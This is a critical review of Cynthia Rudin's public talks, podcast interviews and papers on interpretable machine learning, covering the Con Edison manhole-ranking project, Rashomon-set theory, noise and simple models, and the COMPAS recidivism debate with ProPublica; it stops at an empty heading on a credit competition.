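# Cynthia Rudin's talks, podcast interviews and press profiles on interpretable AI

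## Who Cynthia Rudin is and the power-grid project behind the talks

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University in North Carolina. She designs predictive models whose reasoning people can follow, a field called interpretable machine learning, and directs a laboratory of that name. In October 2021 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) named her the second winner of its $1 million Squirrel AI Award. The citation, given in AIhub's *Cynthia Rudin wins AAAI Squirrel AI Award* (2021), honours both her research and her advocacy of transparent systems. A speaker's biography in *Many Good Models Leads To Amazing Things*, from INFORMS, the main American association for operations research and analytics, also lists the 2025 John McCarthy Award of the International Joint Conference on AI and a 2022 Guggenheim fellowship.

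According to Kingery's *Faculty Cynthia Rudin Wins $1 Million Artificial Intelligence Prize, A ‘New Nobel’*, Rudin earned undergraduate degrees in mathematical physics and music theory at the University at Buffalo and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Princeton, then held posts at New York University, Columbia and MIT before moving to Duke in 2017. In *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, an episode of the statistics podcast Stats + Stories, she traces her interest in the field to a book on learning theory by Vladimir Vapnik. She especially liked its idea that an algorithm learns better from data when something limits what it can learn.

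### The terms and the thesis

In April 2022 Rudin recorded short definitions for journalists, which INFORMS's *What is Interpretable Machine Learning?* (2022) prints in full. An interpretable model is "constrained so that a human can better understand its reasoning processes". A card that gives a patient three points for one symptom and one for another, with a small table to convert the total into a risk, would count. A black box, by contrast, is a formula that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A neural network that labels holiday photographs is a black box because it is so complicated. A lender's proprietary credit formula may be quite simple, but it is still a black box because the applicant cannot see it.

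High-stakes decisions are those that "deeply affect people's lives", and Rudin's examples are parole, bail and serious medical decisions. Recommending a film is a low-stakes decision. Explainable machine learning leaves the black box in place and adds a second model to explain its predictions. A bank does this when it uses a black box to reject a loan application and another program to give a reason, such as late payments on an existing card.

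Tabular data are rows and columns in which each column means something by itself, such as a spreadsheet of loan applicants with their ages, incomes and missed payments. A photograph is raw data, because a single pixel means nothing alone. This distinction limits Rudin's claim about accuracy. Rudin (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the lecture that accompanied the Squirrel AI Award, treated the two kinds of data as very different. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports her as saying that neural networks were then the only technique that worked on raw data, while all methods performed about equally well on tabular data.

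Most of the public appearances popularise a single paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which came out in a journal in 2019. In it, Rudin argued that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. Black boxes are also often no more accurate than interpretable models, particularly when the data have meaningful columns. Rudin allowed that some field might need a black box for a high-stakes decision, but had not come across one.

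The paper gives high-stakes decisions and the need to troubleshoot as the two main reasons for wanting to understand a model. The story Rudin likes to open a talk with is mostly about troubleshooting.

### Predicting which manholes will explode

Con Edison supplies New York City with electricity. The insulation on its old low-voltage underground cables breaks down and can catch fire, sending smoke, flames or a blast out through a manhole. Science News reported in 2010 that iron covers weighing up to 300 pounds could fly several storeys high. Con Edison began preventive inspections in 2004 and asked Columbia University, where Rudin then worked, to help decide which manholes were likely to have the next incident. Manhattan had about 51,000 manholes and service boxes, and a few hundred serious incidents a year.

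The records were messy. Cable data came from the accounting department and went back to the nineteenth century. The best evidence of past events was in "trouble tickets", shorthand notes that dispatchers typed while directing repair crews, which also contained parking information for the company's vehicles. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, a peer-reviewed 2012 paper by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, reports at least 38 ways of writing "service box". The team's first attempt to match cables to manholes by identifier succeeded for only about half of the cable records. Correcting the spelling and assuming that a cable ran to the nearest plausible manhole raised this to about three quarters, but about 5% of the matched records then turned out to describe cables too long to be real.

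The ranking model was much plainer than the data. For each manhole *x* the team computed features *h*₁(*x*), *h*₂(*x*) and so on, such as the number of past events there or the number of cables of a certain age, and added them up with weights learned from past years:

*f*(*x*) = *λ*₁*h*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*h*₂(*x*) + … + *λ*ₙ*h*ₙ(*x*)

A higher score meant a more vulnerable manhole. The team found the weights with Rudin's P-Norm Push algorithm. It assigns a penalty to each manhole that had no serious event, and the penalty grows as that manhole's score approaches or passes the scores of manholes that had a serious event. The algorithm raises each penalty to a power *p* and minimises the sum. When *p* is large, the largest penalties dominate the sum, so the resulting weights mainly keep harmless manholes out of the top of the list, the only part a repair crew is likely to reach.

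At one stage the model relied on the number of neutral cables in a manhole. Con Edison's engineers objected that neutral cables carry no current, so they should predict nothing. On Stats + Stories, Rudin recalls that it took a few months to find the problem. The cable table was a snapshot from one recent date, and crews who repaired a manhole after a serious event often replaced cables and put in more neutrals. A high share of neutral cables therefore indicated a fire that had already happened, but the model was using it to predict future events. Rudin says the model was much better once the team corrected this.

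Rudin and colleagues found a related flaw elsewhere on the grid. Confusion between time zones made the after-effects of some failures appear to come before them, so the models there made perfect predictions for the wrong reasons. Testing the models on historical records would not have exposed either error.

The engineers contributed more than objections. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014), in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, credit one of them, Steve Ierome, with the theory that past trouble at a manhole, even minor trouble, predicts serious trouble later. Testing it meant using the tickets, which the Columbia researchers at first could not read and did not trust. Ierome was right. The engineers' intuition did less well on timing: they expected useful predictions over about 60 days, the early data could not support them, and the team settled on a horizon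 of one year. (With better data it later returned to short-term prediction, with reasonable accuracy.)

To make such conversations routine, the team built a tool that printed everything behind a manhole's rank on one report. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes how they used it to find outliers and remove falsely predictive features. According to the paper, Con Edison's two goals for the model were accuracy and intuitiveness. So the wish for a model that made sense to engineers came partly from the client, which Rudin tends to leave out when she tells her conversion story in talks.

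### The 44% figure

According to AIhub's report of the 2022 lecture, a test on unseen data showed that Con Edison could have reduced manhole events by up to 44% over the period if it had acted on the top 10% of the ranked list.

The number comes from a blind test in the Bronx, in which the researchers ranked 27,212 manholes without access to any data from 2009. Eighteen of those manholes had a serious event that year. Rudin and colleagues report that eight of the 18, or 44%, were in the top tenth of the list and ten were in the top fifth. A random ordering would have put about two in the top tenth, and would put eight or more there less than once in five thousand tries, so the ranking was clearly better than chance. The 44% is imprecise because it rests on only 18 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 69%. The earlier test in Manhattan also beat chance. Science News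 reported that the top 2% of manholes there included 11% of those that had recently had a fire or explosion.

"Reduced by up to 44%" is a bigger claim than "contained 44%". A 44% reduction would have required Con Edison to work on all 2,721 manholes in the top tenth, about 340 for each one that had an event, and the work to prevent every event there. Rudin and colleagues gave some indication in 2014 of what such work could achieve. Among Manhattan's 5,000 most vulnerable manholes, urgent repairs were associated with a 25% reduction in events of all kinds. Fitting a vented cover, which lets gas escape, cut a manhole's yearly chance of a serious event from 1.58% to 0.74%. If those effects carried over to the Bronx, treating the top tenth would have prevented between a tenth and a quarter of the serious events. This rough estimate is probably closer to what Con Edison could have expected, and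 it would still be a good result for an inexpensive ranking of old records.

The Bronx result also says nothing about black boxes, because the published test evaluates only the linear ranking.

### How the black boxes fared

Accounts of the project differ on how much the choice of algorithm mattered. According to the 2012 paper, "any reasonable algorithm will perform well" with well-constructed features and labels, and none will with bad ones. In *Stop Explaining*, Rudin wrote that algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. In the AAAI lecture, she said the team had tried everything from the most basic methods to the most powerful and found no difference in performance.

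In other accounts, the black boxes do worse. Rudin told Stats + Stories that feeding the raw data to a black box did not work. Kingery quotes her in 2021 as saying that the team was getting "more accuracy from simple classical statistics techniques". She told the story again in an April 2026 keynote, and INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) relates that highly accurate black boxes looked promising but failed in practice because engineers could not understand or troubleshoot their recommendations, and that accuracy then improved with interpretable models. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), the black box is "a disaster" whose suggestions made no sense, and the accuracy of the simple models "got much better than the black boxes ever hoped to get".

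Much of the conflict disappears because Rudin is comparing different things. The 1% figure comes from comparing algorithms on the same data. In the August 2026 version, she compares a black box from the start of the project, which used raw records, with later simple models, after the engineers had helped correct both the models and the data. Those corrections could account for nearly all of the second gap.

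According to the April report, the black boxes looked "highly accurate", but this is harder to confirm. They may have scored well on flawed records and still recommended nonsense, roughly as happened with the time zones. But the 2012 and 2014 papers contain no such result for manholes, and "highly accurate" may be the reporter's phrase rather than Rudin's.

The published work therefore supports the version in the AAAI lecture. Neither paper compares a black box with the linear ranking on the manhole data, before or after cleaning, and by the 2012 paper's reasoning, a black box trained on the cleaned data should have done about as well. The benefit of a readable model was in cleaning the data, because an engineer can object to neutral cables only after learning that the model depends on them.

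A defender of explainable machine learning could reply that, for this particular flaw, a list of the variables a black box relied on most would probably have prompted the same objection. Rudin answers in *Stop Explaining* that an incomplete explanation may not help, and that the team then has two models to troubleshoot.

Although Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that black boxes were "not useful nor convincing" with data this complex, their readable ranking depended on a model too large to fit on an index card. The same paper describes how the system used a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to sort trouble tickets into serious events, possible precursors and irrelevant ones. The model used some 5,000 to 7,000 variables in Manhattan and more in Brooklyn.

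Still, the lesson Rudin draws in her talks was already in the 2012 paper, which criticises neural networks for producing uninterpretable solutions and says that managers need to understand a model before they can trust it. Rudin has kept that lesson in her talks but, over the years, has made the black boxes' defeat sound more dramatic than it does in the papers.

### The appearances and what survives of them

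- 2019 and 2020: the keynote at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2019, and episodes of the podcasts TWIML AI, Data Skeptic and Rate of Change, as recordings with an abstract or show notes. The Stats + Stories episode, from about the same time, has a transcript.
- October 2021: the announcement of the Squirrel AI Award, in written reports that quote Rudin.
- December 2021: a talk on interpretable models and the manhole project, for which AI Talks' *Cynthia Rudin* (2021) gives the abstract.
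- 24 February 2022: the AAAI lecture, on video and in AIhub's written report.
- April 2022: the INFORMS definitions, as audio with a transcript.
- April 2026: the keynote at the INFORMS Analytics+ conference, in an abstract and a written report.
- 19 August 2026: the AIhub interview, published as questions and answers.

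## The conference keynotes from 2019 to 2026: when a simple model can match a complex one

In Rudin's power-grid project, a simple model did as well as complicated ones. In her KDD keynote in Anchorage, Alaska, on 8 August 2019, she asked how an analyst could tell beforehand whether the same would happen with other data. By her 2025 and 2026 keynotes, she was also offering a theory of why simple models so often match complex ones.

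### Looking before searching

A simple model is easy to read but can be very hard to find. The abstract of the keynote *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?* compares a neural network with a sparse decision tree, a short flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. An accurate neural network is much easier to get, because limiting a model's size can make the search for the best one exponentially harder. With twenty yes-or-no facts about each person, there are about 760 million possible trees with three layers of questions and about five billion billion with four. Rudin therefore wanted some sign, before anyone ran the search, that a simple and accurate model existed.

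Her starting point was an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, found a way to measure it. (A later version appeared in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*.) Write *L*(*f*) for the error of a model *f* on the data, *b* for the best model under consideration, and *θ* for a small tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* for which

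*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*b*) + *θ*

The Rashomon ratio is that set's share of all the models under consideration.

Suppose a bank considers 2,000 models, and the best one makes wrong predictions for 27% of past applicants. With a tolerance of two percentage points, every model with an error rate of 29% or less belongs to the Rashomon set. If 60 models qualify, the Rashomon ratio is 3%. Now suppose that 100 of the 2,000 models, distributed at random, are simple enough to fit on an index card. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is about 96%. If only two models qualified, a ratio of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

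Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove a result of this kind, but they call the random scattering artificial. Their more realistic theorem has two main conditions: every complex model must have a simple one close to it, and a small change to a model must change its error only slightly. A Rashomon set with enough room around its good models must then contain simple ones too. The conditions are plausible, but the researchers concede that most are hard to check for the methods and data people use.

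### The easy calculation

Counting the good models directly is usually impractical. The abstract mentions "an easy calculation" to use instead but doesn't describe it. *KDD 2019* (2019), a blog post by an audience member, describes it as running several machine learning methods and comparing their accuracies. If methods that work in very different ways do about equally well, there are probably many good models, and it is worth searching for a simple one.

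To test the idea, Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five common algorithms on 38 public datasets: logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and CART, a method from 1984 that builds a single decision tree. Nobody can count all the models these algorithms might produce, so the researchers used decision trees with seven layers as a stand-in. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data and estimated how many came within five percentage points of the lowest error any of the algorithms had reached.

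In the researchers' tests, the five algorithms agreed to within about five points whenever the ratio was large, and their accuracy held up on new data. A large ratio was around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ of one per cent, against 10⁻⁴⁰ or less for a small one. These ratios are useful only for comparing one dataset with another, because there are so many possible seven-layer trees that even a huge number of good ones is a tiny share.

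The study shows that large ratios go with agreement among the algorithms, but the easy calculation relies on the reverse inference, from agreement to a large ratio, which sometimes fails. Semenova, Rudin and Parr write only that agreement "may" indicate a large ratio. On some datasets all five algorithms did well although the measured ratio was small, perhaps because correlated variables had distorted the measurement. The algorithms could also agree because they had all found practically the same model. To check for this, the researchers suggest comparing predictions person by person, since equally accurate models that err on different people are different models.

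The test can also mislead in the other direction. Rudin now tells audiences not to use CART, because it chooses one question at a time and often misses the best tree. If CART does worse than a random forest, a good small tree may still exist.

Five points is also a large margin for high-stakes decisions, since it means 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. The researchers say their results did not seem sensitive to the tolerance, but a hospital or court would want to see the actual gap. I would treat the easy calculation as a reason to start looking for a simple model, which is roughly how the abstract presents it.

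The blogger found the talk "very thought provoking". The abstract says it is unclear whether extra complexity is always needed, but a consultant, Jaroudy (2019), in *We need to talk about interpretable machine learning and embracing robust experimentation*, heard a bolder message, that the trend towards complexity was neither necessary nor helpful. Jaroudy's own conclusion was milder than that. It was that any loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is probably much smaller than people think, which is the version the evidence from 2019 best supports.

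### Where the methods tie

In her 2022 AAAI lecture, Rudin distinguished between tables and raw data. AIhub reports that she included very sparse models among the methods that perform equally well on tables. Her example was 2HELPS2B, a scoring system that helps doctors prevent brain damage in critically ill patients by detecting seizures. It uses measurements from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors can memorise the whole model from its name, and it is now widely used. Designing it was much harder than memorising it, because Rudin's team had to find the small group of features that together best predicted seizures.

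Three years later, Rudin (2025) drew a different distinction in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, between noisy and non-noisy problems. She expects simple models to match complex ones on noisy problems. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the right answer is fixed. Predicting what borrowers will do is noisy, because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and then no model can be right about both.

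The amount of noise in the data is a better guide to whether a simple model can match a complex one than whether the data comes in a table. Tables often describe people, whose behaviour is noisy, but a table can also record the output of a complicated rule with no randomness. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) accept that the Rashomon set may be extremely small in that case, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the paper behind the later keynotes. They use the same point against explainable machine learning. The output of a finished black box is a fixed, complicated function, so a simple imitation of it will usually lose accuracy, even where a simple model of the real outcomes would not.

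Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, a critic who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), reported in 2001 that a large scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm and that he missed it because the only simple models he considered were linear models and CART trees. A linear model of reoffending has to change a person's risk by the same amount for every year of age. A generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, can let the risk fall through early adulthood and then level off. It is still easy to read, since each curve fits on a small chart.

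Computers have improved too. On FICO's credit records, a modern program took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven end points and about 72% accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven other methods on the same records and found accuracies from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an interpretable two-layer model. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. Most of the differences are within the margin of error.

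That is good evidence for one noisy dataset, but it no longer tests against the strongest competition. The comparison leaves out TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Its developers report that it beats carefully tuned boosted trees on small tables. A better average over many datasets does not refute Rudin's claim about noisy outcomes, but it does make "all methods perform similarly" too broad. FICO's records of about 10,000 applicants would be a fair test of TabPFN against a scorecard.

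Rudin's wording has become more careful. In *Many Good Models Leads To…*, the slides for her 2025 keynote at the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD, she writes that most algorithms other than CART will perform similarly "for many problems" with noisy tabular data.

### Why noise favours simple models

In her 2025 and 2026 keynotes, Rudin uses noise to explain why simple models can match complex ones. Her argument has four steps and comes mainly from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

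First, noise makes a model's error harder to measure. If a model is wrong about 10% of people and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model becomes wrong about 26%. On a test of 100 people, the typical random error in that figure grows from 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points. Noise also brings models' error rates closer together. A second model that was wrong about 14% of people becomes wrong about 28.4%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of three points, the second model moves from outside the Rashomon set to inside it.

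Next, this uncertainty makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. A complex model can fit accidents in the training data and then do badly on new cases. For every model in the set *R* of truly good models, Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true error − training error ≤ (2/(3*n*)) log(|*R*|/*δ*) + √((2*σ*²/*n*) log(|*R*|/*δ*))

Here *n* is the number of cases, |*R*| is the number of models in the set, and *σ*² is the largest error variance of any model in the set. Noise raises *σ*² and so widens the possible gap.

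The third step depends on the analyst, who tests the model on data held back from training, sees the gap and chooses a simpler kind of model. The researchers added noise to four real datasets and used this procedure to choose the depth of a CART tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the chosen tree.

Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complex one. Allowing decision trees an extra layer adds some good trees but far more bad ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved this for trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets. A larger share of good models gives the analyst a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

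Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that she turned to mathematics because people would not accept her experiments, and a proof is harder to argue with. She said her group now has several results that hold under very general conditions. But the 2023 paper states that its link between noise and a large Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments. In one, the researchers reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. This is decent support, but it does not prove that any given noisy dataset has a simple model as good as the best black box.

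The argument weakens as the dataset grows. A hundred times as many cases make the second term of the formula ten times smaller, if the number of good models stays the same. With enough data, an analyst can reasonably use a complex model again, and if the risk depends on many factors in a complicated way, that model may find the pattern despite the noise. So I expect simple models to do best, relative to black boxes, on noisy tables of moderate size. Many medical and criminal justice datasets are like that, but the records of a large bank or insurer may not be.

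Rudin, Zhong and colleagues go further than this, writing that people can tell whether a large Rashomon set will exist before they see the data, knowing only that noise is present. Their practical advice is more cautious. They recommend fitting black boxes first to find out what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with an interpretable model. This is close to the easy calculation of 2019, and it would reveal the cases in which the theory fails.

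### Returning every good model

Rudin argues that if many good models exist, an algorithm should not return just one. An expert who sees a flaw in that one model has to explain it to an analyst, who changes the settings and runs the program again, perhaps many times. She calls this the interaction bottleneck. In the abstract of another talk, *Simpler Machine Learning Models for a Complicated World*, she says it is why interpretable models are so hard to design.

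Her alternative is to compute the whole Rashomon set and let the expert choose. TreeFARMS, a program from her group and its collaborators, finds every sparse decision tree whose combined score for error and size is close to the best. A companion tool, TimberTrek, displays the trees for people to explore. One example shows the 1,365 best trees for a set of arrest records that journalists had gathered to examine COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts rearrest. If a criminologist insists that more past offences must never lower a person's predicted risk, the computer can remove every tree that breaks this rule without any new training. The same method works for fairness requirements added later.

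Finding the whole set requires much more computation than finding one model, but Rudin, Zhong and colleagues say it takes only minutes for most problems of reasonable size. I find this the most useful proposal in the keynotes, because it gives experts a practical way to act on objections like the one Con Edison's engineers raised about neutral cables.

Two models that are each wrong about 27% of loan applicants can disagree about as many as 54% of them. Someone may get a loan under one good model and not under another, and accuracy can't determine which model to use. Rudin and her co-authors treat this disagreement as information, because an analyst who has the whole set of good models can report the highest and lowest predictions they give for a person. A bank can then see which cases are uncertain, but it still needs a defensible reason for its choice of model.

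In its account of the April 2026 keynote, INFORMS writes that the bottleneck moves from computation to the interaction between people and machines. That seems right to me, even though one of the 2025 slides reads "No More Interaction Bottleneck", because somebody still has to choose among 1,365 trees. Rudin also discussed a study of mammograms in the 2026 keynote, and she told institutions that they had no justification for using black boxes by default where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models do just as well.

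### Simple and interpretable are different things

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, raised a different problem in 2022 after reading the abstract of one of Rudin's talks, which said that "simpler, interpretable models would be better". He asked whether she should separate simplicity from interpretability. In political polling, he finds a model easier to interpret if it adjusts for respondents' education, even though the adjustment makes it more complicated. He sees no advantage in being able to write such a model on an index card.

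Rudin agreed. She replied that what counts as interpretable depends entirely on the field, and that she also works on interpretable neural networks for images. That talk was about sparse models because she finds them useful in medicine, criminal justice and energy.

Her reply settles the question of definition, but it also limits what the theory can do. The theorems are about models from a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A pollster can learn from them that a smaller model may predict just as well, but Gelman's pollster wants a larger one. A big Rashomon set may well contain that larger model too, since it can include models that suit many kinds of preference, but the pollster would have to check.

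## The podcasts of 2019 and 2020: parole, credit and the case against secret models

With general listeners, Rudin relies less on theorems than on cases in which a secret or complicated model seems to have hurt someone. TWIML AI's *The Problem with Black Boxes with Cynthia Rudin* (2019), an interview requested by a listener, covered her paper against explaining black boxes and how interpretable models make decisions less prone to error. Later the same month, Duke Engineering's *Opening the Black Box* (2019), an episode of the university's podcast Rate of Change, covered parole, air pollution and credit. On Stats + Stories, she discussed some of the same topics and attacked a famous piece of journalism. On Data Skeptic (2020), she discussed a competition whose rules her team had broken.

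### A parole hearing and a layer of ash

Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, had gone ten years without a disciplinary action when the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Miranda Volborth, who hosts Rate of Change, tells the story from reporting by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler. Rodriguez compared his questionnaire with those of other prisoners and began to suspect that someone had entered the wrong answer to question 19, about his disciplinary record. In slides for a later talk, Rudin presents the miscalculation as fact. She may well be right, but Rodriguez could not recompute the score because the formula is a trade secret.

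Rudin thinks such mistakes happen all the time. In her slides, she calculates that if staff enter 137 answers by hand and get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. The 1% is an assumption, and the 137 is disputed. The questionnaire does have 137 items, according to *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance. But equivant (formerly Northpointe), the maker of COMPAS, says the risk assessment uses "six inputs only" in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article. Most of the other questions assess a person's needs.

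Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who represented the company, criticised Rudin for the same figure in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2020. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker conceded that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The two sides are partly counting different things. The company's guide describes that score as a sum of two ages and three subscales, each of which combines several answers.

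With 26 answers, the chance of a mistake falls from 75% to about 23%. With three facts, such as age, sex and number of past offences, it is about 3%. So Rudin's point holds, but less strongly than listeners heard. Her most striking example is weaker still. On Rate of Change she asked why the company needed to know whether a person's mother had ever been arrested. None of the documented subscales for the two reoffending scores seems to include that question, so the answer probably doesn't affect either score. Rudin and her co-authors instead ask a better question, whether anyone should collect such private information at all.

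A short, public formula can also produce wrong results. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the defendant was released and killed a bystander before trial. Rudin and her colleagues cite this case and argue that errors are easier to find in a simple model.

Rudin's other favourite example comes from the 2018 California wildfires. She told Stats + Stories that Google had replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) air quality index with a machine learning model from the company BreezoMeter. People then reported a layer of ash on their cars while the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. In the 2019 paper, Rudin says several other models rated the air as dangerously bad, and that the public will never find out what went wrong.

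That is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it is weaker evidence against complexity. The fault might have been in the sensors, the data feed or the formula, and an interpretable model given the same bad readings could have failed the same way. Rudin compares the model with the EPA's index, which was free and thoroughly tested.

Her healthcare example on Stats + Stories has a similar limit. A model chose patients for extra services by predicting the cost of their care. Black patients received less expensive care, so the model underestimated how ill they were. A scoring system that fitted on an index card would have made the same mistake if its designers had also built it to predict cost, though people reading the card might have asked sooner what the points measured.

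### A rule short enough to recite

On Rate of Change, Rudin recited a complete model that she called "just as accurate as COMPAS" at predicting arrest within two years. It came from CORELS, an algorithm that builds short lists of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, describe how it works. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

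share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* set at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. The program builds lists one rule at a time and abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no extension of it will beat the best list found so far. The final list is provably the best one on the training data. The search took less than a minute on the records from Broward County, Florida.

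The rule Rudin stated aloud differs from the published one in two places. Both predict an arrest for anyone who meets at least one of three conditions.

| | Published by Angelino and colleagues | Spoken on Rate of Change |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Aged 18–20 and male | Aged 18–20 |
| Second condition | Aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences | The same |
| Third condition | More than three prior offences | At least three prior offences |

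The rule as described on the podcast therefore predicts arrest for a 19-year-old woman with no record and for a 40-year-old with exactly three priors, but the rule in the paper predicts arrest for neither. These look like slips of the tongue. The first slip matters more because it hides that the published rule treats young men and young women differently, which a judge or defence lawyer might well object to. A listener can catch this kind of error only when the real model is public.

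The written versions of the rule list also vary. An example at the front of the CORELS paper gives the age range in the second condition as 21–23, and Rudin's slides start the age range in the first condition at 19. Some of this variation is ordinary instability in the data. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the records. Seven runs gave essentially the list in the table, and three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors.

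On the records left out, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from one tenth of the data to another, so this is a tie. Both performances were modest. About 46% of the people in the data later faced a new charge, so a model that predicted no new charge for anyone would have been right 54% of the time.

Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is therefore fair for this test, but the test has limits. The researchers reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, counting a score of five or more as a yes, which discards any extra information in the full scale. The rule lists also had an advantage because CORELS learned them from other people in the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS for wider use. In 2018, equivant made a related complaint about a different, two-question model, which nobody had tested on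 an outside sample.

The data are flawed too. ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the records, meant its two-year file to cover only people it could follow for at least two years, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error biased the sample. Angelino and colleagues started from the same 7,214 records, so the 66% figures may not reliably estimate how often either model is right. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object more broadly to using such datasets as benchmarks without accounting for how criminal justice works.

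Angelino and colleagues wrote that they were not advocating the use of these specific models, and Rudin repeated this in 2020. She uses the three-line rule to challenge the company to say what its customers are paying for, if the rule does as well as COMPAS. Other studies she cites, using other datasets, also found that simple models predict reoffending as well as complicated ones, so her challenge does not depend only on the Broward County data.

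### The quarrel with ProPublica

ProPublica had collected the Florida records for "Machine Bias", its 2016 investigation, which accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It found that among people who were not charged again, COMPAS had more often rated Black defendants as risky, and among people who were, it had more often rated white defendants as safe. In a regression, race was still associated with the scores after ProPublica controlled for age, sex and criminal history.

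On Stats + Stories, Rudin said the story "was all wrong" and called it bad data science. She does not dispute that the error rates were uneven, but her slides attribute this to the data, because Black defendants in Broward County were younger and had more priors. When Angelino and colleagues checked the three-line rule, which does not use race, they found much the same disparity.

Rudin objects to ProPublica's regression, which sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If scores fall steeply with age among the young, an 18-year-old will score well above a 24-year-old in the same group. If the Black defendants in that group are also younger on average, the regression will attribute to race a difference caused by age.

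Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and looked at the lower edge of the points, where they expected to find people with no earlier record. According to the company's guide, that edge should have been a straight line, but along it the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Jackson and Mendoza replied that the guide gave only an informal description, and Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!"

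The researchers then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

The criticism of the age groups is convincing, but the positive finding is less certain. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they suspected that those subscales were closely correlated with race. Their method also found only a weak link between COMPAS and criminal history, which the company's guide lists as an input. The link became somewhat clearer after the company pointed out that it counts arrests rather than charges. Since the method nearly missed a known input, it could also have missed an indirect effect of race.

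Rudin made a stronger claim on Stats + Stories than in the 2020 paper. She told the podcast that all of ProPublica's examples of mismatched defendants turned out to be typographical errors. The paper lists people with long records and low scores, but says that nobody outside the company can tell whether these are errors.

Criminologists had attacked "Machine Bias" earlier in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica's published defence, also from 2016, answers the company, Northpointe. In *July 2016 Archive* (2016), ProPublica's journalists say they re-examined the data and stand by their conclusions. *Technical Response to Northpointe* argues that the company had compared the races without correcting for age, gender and prior crimes. After that correction, Black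 defendants with higher scores turned out to be less risky than comparable white defendants. This defence came three and a half years before Rudin's paper and does not address the bend in the age curve.

ProPublica's figures on unequal mistakes still hold, but that regression probably doesn't support its claim about what is inside the formula. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledged, as she did not on the podcast, that they could find the flaws only because ProPublica's journalists had published their data and code.

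Rudin does not oppose risk scores. She told Stats + Stories that age and criminal history partly reflect where the police choose to look, but that decisions made without statistics are worse, because a known bias in a model can at least be reduced.

### The credit competition

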